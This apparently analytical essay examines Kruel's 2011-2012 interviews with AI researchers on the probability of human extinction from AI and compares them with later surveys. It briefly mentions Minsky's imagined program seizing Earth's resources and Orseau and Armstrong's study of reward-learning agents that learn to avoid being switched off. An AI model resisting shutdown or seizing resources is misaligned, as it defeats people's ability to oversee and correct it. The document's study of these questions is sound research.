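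Minsky had imagined a program taking over the Earth's resources to settle this same hypothesis. The proof did not require that, but this is only mildly reassuring, because Minsky's point was about a machine able to seize those resources, and whoever produced the proof did not need one.

### Whether the danger was too remote to matter

Several respondents weren't worried in 2011 and 2012 because they thought capable AI was a long way off. Plaisted thought the problems of AI were too difficult for him to worry about the danger yet. Bentley saw no real risk "for a very long time" and wished researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Tromp expected computers to be good only at well-defined, specialised tasks for the rest of his life, which he put at about 40 years. Uther thought a few people should work on safety but didn't consider the work urgent.

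There were good reasons for thinking this. AI researchers had been promising too much since the 1950s, and Plaisted noted that human-level AI always seems to come later than people think. It is also hard to make a machine safe when nobody knows how it will work. But Plaisted said he had no idea how long human-level AI would take. Someone with no idea should allow a reasonable chance that it will take 20 years, and preparing for it might take as long.

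A reader of the first group post compared the experts to the leading physicists of 1930, most of whom dismissed the atomic bomb. Ernest Rutherford had split the atom and still didn't believe anyone could get useful energy from it, while Leo Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction. Kruel replied that experts can also be too hopeful. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms, which turned out to be impossible. Both examples are fair, and they suggest that experts' confidence about a distant technology deserves little weight, whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

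Tromp's forecast has fared worst. Within about a decade, a single model could write programs, translate and discuss medicine, none of which is a narrow task in his sense. Gács said jokes about the stupidity of machines would take at least 80 more years to become outdated. People still make them, so his forecast still holds, if only because it was so cautious. Bentley's comparison with a frog is difficult to score because a language model is far better than a frog at anything involving words but worse at catching flies.

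### Which low estimates lose support

Faster AI progress weakens a low estimate of extinction risk only if the estimate depended on AI being far away. It doesn't weaken the argument that AI would be harmless whenever it arrived.

| Main basis for seeing little danger | Respondents | Effect of faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI is far off | Cohen, Tromp, Plaisted | Loses most of its support |
| AI is far off, and clever AI would be harmless | Bentley | Loses part of its support |
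| AI would not threaten people, or people could stop it | Hayes, Anderson, Hall, Carrier, Gács | Little direct effect |
| No reason given | Finin, Rohrer, Nilsson | Depends on their dates |

Cohen's "near zero" depends most clearly on when he gave it, because he based it on how far off general reasoning seemed at the time. His reasoning therefore gives little support to a figure near zero in late 2026. Bentley's second argument was that intelligent computers would be stupid to get in the way of a species as deadly as humans. That argument may be weak, but its strength doesn't depend on the date.

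Anderson can't have been relying on distance, because she gave human-level AI a 90% chance by 2034 and still put extinction at 0.00%. The same method helps with people who gave no reasons. Suppose that Finin ignored Kruel's condition and gave an overall forecast for the next hundred years. He put the chance of human-level AI in that time at 50%, so his conditional estimate would be

0.1% / 0.5 = 0.2%.

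The time he expected AI to take to arrive therefore halved his figure at most. Rohrer gave a 90% chance of AI by 2072, so his upper limit would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%. Nilsson's dates make as little difference. All three must have thought that AI would probably be harmless once it existed, whatever their reasons.

The effect is much larger for someone who thought AI itself unlikely. A person who gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving this century, and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it did, had an overall risk estimate of 0.1%. If they now give human-level AI a 95% chance, that estimate rises to 1.9%, although their answer to Kruel's conditional question is still 2%.

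If AI arrives early, the conditional estimate can also rise, because people have less time to prepare. Plaisted expected people to take safeguards, and Nilsson wanted spending on safety to grow as AI came closer. In answering "pretty low", Orseau also assumed that people would prepare. He expected researchers to think hard about the consequences once someone had demonstrated a weaker system that would clearly grow to human level. How much this helps depends on how long the weaker system takes to reach human level, which Orseau guessed would be five to twenty years.

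## How to infer mainstream opinion from the spread

AI Impacts' summary of the risk answers is that most respondents seem to have found human extinction as a result of human-level AI implausible. This is roughly right about the people who rated the risk, but it is weaker evidence about AI researchers in general. The answers printed beneath the summary are a poor guide to the range of opinion.

### The AI Impacts summary

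AI Impacts prints eleven shortened answers, which it calls an arbitrary selection. They include all three from the first group post, four of the five from the third, and the first four from the fourth. Whoever compiled them probably worked through the posts in order, skipped the second, and stopped partway through the fourth. Nothing suggests that the compiler wanted to make the risk look small, since the selection includes Dyer's prediction that humans will survive only if their "robot masters" allow it.

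The selection of eleven answers is still misleading. It leaves out Legg, Loveland and Nilsson, and the highest probability of extinction in it is Gács's 1%. Two of the shortened answers also sound less worried than the originals. Wang's stops before he says that AI could lead to human extinction, and Korb's omits his warning that people must do a good job of building it. The unattributed answer is Tromp's. AI Impacts prints the older wording of the question above the answers, with the caveat that Kruel asked "something like" it, but seven of the eleven people had answered the January 2012 version.

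Whether "most" is accurate depends on who is counted. Fifteen people rated the risk as low. Ten put it at about 1% or less, counting Littman's "epsilon" and Cohen's "near zero", and the other five used words such as "tiny" or "unlikely". The fifteen exclude Schmidhuber, whose "low" covered only a few months.

| People counted | Number | Share who rated the risk as low |
|---|---|---|
| Those who rated it, without Schmidhuber | 17 | 88% |
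| Everyone interviewed on LessWrong | 28 | 54% |
| Everyone on the LessWrong index | 36 | 42% |
| Everyone Kruel emailed, if there were 400 | 400 | 4% |

Uther, Tromp and Loosemore gave no rating but doubted that the danger Kruel described was real or near. Adding them makes eighteen, which is most of the people in the LessWrong interviews but exactly half of the thirty-six in the whole series. "Most" is true of the whole series only if at least one of the eight people on Kruel's own site agreed with them.

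### Averages and medians

Ten respondents gave a figure or a numerical limit for extinction. Eight of their answers are about 1% or lower, and two, Loveland's and Legg's, are higher. The median is 0.1%, since the two middle answers, Finin's and Demski's, are both 0.1%. If Rohrer's "< 1%" meant something much smaller, the median could fall to about 0.055%, which makes little practical difference.

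The verbal answers can make little difference to this either. Littman and Cohen surely meant less than 1%, and seven others gave numbers below 1%. That makes nine of the seventeen people in the first row of the table, so the median is below 1% whatever Levesque meant by "low".

An arithmetic mean gives a very different impression. Taking the midpoint of Legg's range, Rohrer's upper limit, and zero for Anderson, Carrier and Hayes, the mean is

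(95 + 27.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 10 ≈ 12.5%.

Loveland's answer accounts for 9.5 of those 12.5 percentage points, and without it the mean is 3.3%. His 95% included gradual replacement, so most of the mean comes from an answer to a different question. The 12.5% mean is also close to the averages in some later surveys, a coincidence that could easily be mistaken for agreement.

A geometric mean doesn't work here because Hayes and Anderson answered zero, and a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Replacing their zeros with 0.001% gives a geometric mean of about 0.0035% for the ten answers, but leaving out Carrier's 10⁻²⁰ then raises it to about 0.19%, more than fifty times as much. The answer of Carrier, a historian, would therefore largely determine the estimate of what AI researchers believed. The median avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how extreme the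 highest and lowest answers are.

### People working on general AI and everyone else

AI Impacts classes 27 of the participants as 10 AGI researchers, 13 other AI researchers, one futurist and three people who fit none of these groups. They are the ones whose forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were detailed enough for a data set on dates. Hayes refused to give a date, so he is presumably not among them, though he gave one of the firmest answers on extinction. The classification is therefore a poor guide to who rated the risk of extinction.

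A direct comparison relies on very few people, because only twelve answers (the ten numerical ones plus Littman's and Cohen's) can be placed above or below 1%. Three of the twelve respondents, Legg, Demski and Anderson, worked on general AI. One of these three gave a figure above 1%, as did one of the other nine.

That looks like a threefold difference, 33% against 11%, but chance could easily produce it. If the two high answers fell at random among the twelve people, the probability that at least one would belong to the general-AI group is

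1 − (9/12 × 8/11) ≈ 45%.

To detect a difference of this size reliably, Kruel would have needed about fifty people in each group, which is more than the whole series contains. The median is 0.1% both for the three people in general AI and for the seven others who gave figures.

There may still be a real difference, since Müller and Bostrom found a threefold one between people at conferences on general AI and the most cited authors. Kruel's sample is too small to confirm or contradict this. In his interviews, researchers within each group also disagreed about whether safety research mattered. Loosemore and Anderson both worked on general AI, but Loosemore called safety research essential and Anderson called it not very important. Korb and Finin, who did not work on general AI, disagreed just as sharply.

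### Whether low answers mean low danger

Readers at the time disagreed about what to conclude from the low estimates. Under the first group post, one called the answers "great news" and told the others to raise their estimates of humanity's chance of surviving the century, reasoning that if the people who know most about AI see no danger, there probably isn't much.

Another reader drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who deny a threat are less likely to prevent it, so if these researchers were influential, their lack of concern was a danger. The first reader objected that nobody can be depressed by both "we're all going to die" and "everything is going to be fine".

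The objection rests on a rule of probability. Before hearing an expert's answer, a person's estimate of the danger must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(danger) = P(danger | "fine") × P("fine") + P(danger | "worried") × P("worried")

If one answer raises the estimate, the other has to lower it. The second reader had not broken this rule, because they said that more concern among researchers would be encouraging. Someone can consistently believe that a worried field is safer because it takes precautions.

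How much the answers should reassure anyone depends on how likely researchers would be to say "fine" even if the danger were real, and on how independent their opinions are. Suppose 90% would say so if AI were safe and 70% if it were dangerous. For someone who starts with a 20% estimate of the danger, or odds of 1 to 4, one reassuring answer multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9 and lowers the estimate to about 16%. Fifteen independent answers would lower it to about 0.6%. But if all fifteen people are repeating a view they picked up from the same colleagues and textbooks, their answers provide little more evidence than one answer would, and the estimate stays near 16%.

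#### The right kind of expert

A common reply was that most respondents were experts on the wrong subject. The reader who worried about unconcerned researchers thought narrow AI and general AI were "two different fields, the names of which are misleadingly similar". On this view, Hayes's knowledge of logic and databases gave him no special authority on machines that could do everything. The reader would have found the same answers much scarier from a respected researcher in general AI.

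Hayes saw some of these comments before answering whether he knew the formal theories of ideal AI. He said he was familiar with Solomonoff induction, the mathematical theory of prediction on which AIXI is based, and with Hutter's work and the field generally. He regarded this work as part of the background theory of computer science, not directly relevant to AI practice, and did not expect it to produce a "quantum leap" in general AI.

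He was largely right about that, since the makers of today's most capable systems did not build them by approximating AIXI. But this doesn't support his estimate of zero, because a machine can be dangerous without resembling AIXI.

The complaint about expertise applies to more than the sceptics. Counting only people in general AI would keep Legg's high range, but also Demski's 0.1% and Anderson's 0.00%. Extinction also depends on whether companies would notice a problem and whether governments would act, and a researcher in general AI has no special knowledge of either.

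In a comment on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, a reader said that Bentley had answered like a climate scientist dealing with a climate change denier. The comparison may describe his tone, but it gives his opinion too much authority. Climate scientists have long temperature records and models they have tested against them. Bentley had no comparable evidence about human-level AI, as he more or less admitted when he called his answers "educated guesses".

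#### Attitudes and facts

In the comments on XiXiDu's interview with Schmidhuber, a reader asked why anyone should survey AI experts when they had been wrong so often. The reader thought that experts asked in 1960 would have predicted human-level AI by about 1980, and that taxi drivers might have done better. Another reader replied that the series was "an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission", so it was useful even if the researchers were mistaken.

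This fits the aim Kruel gave in his email template on LessWrong, but it sets a high standard for the sample. One respondent with a good argument is enough for someone trying to learn whether AI is dangerous, however Kruel found that person. How he chose respondents matters more than their arguments, though, if the goal is to learn what the field believed, and he did not choose them at random.

#### Familiarity with the arguments

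In the comments on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, a reader argued that the researchers' answers on extinction carried little information because the researchers lacked the context to think about AI risk and did not seem to know Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals. Kruel doubted that reading Omohundro's paper would change their minds, since it had not convinced him and he took the risk much more seriously than they did.

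Rayhawk thought that not knowing the formal theories might also explain why an expert saw no route to a self-improving machine. He also suspected that some experts reasoned badly about waiting, perhaps assuming that safety work could be put off until more was known without asking how much harm the delay would do if the danger turned out to be real. He suggested testing for this by asking experts what benefit to everyone alive they would give up for certainty about some technical unknown, though he worried that the question would sound exaggerated.

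Several respondents who gave low figures knew the subject well, so the interviews give little support to the idea that ignorance explains those figures. Demski had discussed the risk with Yudkowsky and gave 0.1%. Nilsson recommended one of Omohundro's articles to Kruel and gave 0.01%. Carrier followed the Singularity Institute's work and gave the lowest figure above zero. Of the respondents who clearly knew the argument for the risk, only Legg gave a high figure.

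Four or five people are too few to settle the question, and a more recent survey points the other way. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's point. Learning about the argument may make people worry, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The survey can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

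### What respondents said about their colleagues

Kruel also asked most of the earlier respondents how awareness of AI risk compared with the ideal level. Their replies are useful evidence about mainstream opinion because they describe other people's awareness. A respondent can accurately report that colleagues never discuss the subject, whether or not the respondent is worried about it.

Schmidhuber wrote that some people in AI were interested in the risks, "but most don't think it's relevant right now". Levesque said awareness and concern were low because the technology was far behind what people had once predicted. Uther thought most people weren't worried and shouldn't be. Nilsson, Plaisted and Legg thought awareness was lower than it should be. Years later, Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, and that many found that sort of thing "completely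 bonkers".

A few answers don't fit this picture. Rohrer called awareness "High", and Bentley said that researchers were well aware of the potential risks, though he thought the idea had been blown out of proportion. Demski thought awareness among researchers had been too low until recently but was now about right. Hayes and Pape thought people overestimated the risks, but they seem to have had the public in mind, since Hayes blamed popular books and Pape blamed films and scientists who oversold their work.

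These accounts suggest a mainstream view slightly different from the one in AI Impacts' summary. Most researchers probably thought the danger was too remote to deserve their attention, and many may never have considered human extinction, let alone judged it implausible. Each respondent could describe only the people they knew, but respondents from robotics, logic, neural networks and general AI mostly gave similar accounts.

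### Comparison with later surveys

Later surveys have produced much higher figures. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports a median probability of 5% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is fifty times Kruel's median of 0.1%, but much of the gap may come from differences in method.

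| | Kruel's interviews | Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | Chosen by Kruel | Authors at six leading venues |
| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction or a severe, permanent loss of power |
| Condition | Someone has built a self-modifying AGI without a proof of safety | None |
| Answers | Published under people's names | Anonymous |

The second outcome is broader, which should raise the later figure. The alignment researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed thought permanent disempowerment was 3.4 times as likely as extinction. If the same ratio held for the researchers in the 2023 survey, their 5% would imply about 1.5% for extinction alone. Kruel's condition should raise the earlier figure, since the same people ought to give extinction a higher probability under that condition than overall.

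Even within the 2023 survey, small changes in wording had large effects. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely AI advances of any kind were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and another how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet the median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made a disaster easier to imagine.

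The format of the answers matters too. In another question, researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the last. A list like this encourages people to put a few per cent on every option, while an email lets them write "Zero" or "epsilon". Müller and Bostrom used a similar list, and the most cited authors in their survey averaged 8% for existential catastrophe. They answered at almost the same time as Kruel's respondents, so a change in opinion over time can't explain their much higher figure. Part of the gap arises because 8% is a mean, which a few high answers can raise.

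Grace and her colleagues asked the five-option question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5% each time. If Kruel's 0.1% were comparable, the typical researcher's estimate would have risen fiftyfold between 2012 and 2016, then stayed the same even after ChatGPT was released. More likely, most of the apparent rise came from asking different people a different question in a different way.

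The newest evidence is also hard to compare. In Field's 2025 survey, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That statement concerns what researchers should do, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could agree with it. The 2026 paper on the Harvard event reports a survey of the event's audience, so its results are weak evidence of what researchers think.

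AI Impacts also returned to interviews in 2023. It asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but spent most of each interview on the evidence they found convincing. Like Kruel's series, these interviews are more useful for the researchers' arguments than for their average estimate. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the results as evidence for claims about AI risk, not as an unbiased review.

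Concern among AI researchers has probably grown since 2012, as Legg's recollection and the many prominent signatures on the 2023 statement about extinction suggest. But the field has also grown, and many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 were students, or not yet in the field, when Kruel sent his emails. Average concern could therefore have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

### Whether respondents changed their minds

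The best evidence of changing opinion would be new answers from the same people to the same question. Nobody has repeated the interviews, and Nilsson died in 2019. Several of the others have since discussed the subject publicly, but clear reversals are hard to find.

Demski, whom Yudkowsky had once turned down, later joined MIRI as a researcher and wrote *Embedded Agency* (2019) with Scott Garrabrant, about how hard it is for a machine to reason about a world it is part of. Taking the job suggests that he came to give safety a higher priority, though not necessarily that he raised his estimate of 0.1%. He had already told Kruel that safety deserved moderately more of the money spent on AI.

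Orseau told Kruel that the risk would be low if people took it seriously, and he later worked on it himself. He joined DeepMind and, with Stuart Armstrong, wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being switched off if interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods don't have this problem and that others can be modified to avoid it.

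Most of the sceptics who later commented again had changed their views little. Littman published a 2015 article headlined "'Rise of the Machines' Is Not a Likely Future". In a chapter on common myths about AI for a 2018 European Parliament publication, Bentley again argued that fears of runaway intelligence were misplaced. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Schmidhuber told the Guardian that the rise of AI was inevitable but that people should not fear it. People with a firm public position are more likely to be asked about it again, so the silence of someone like Finin or Rohrer is not evidence that they still hold their old views.
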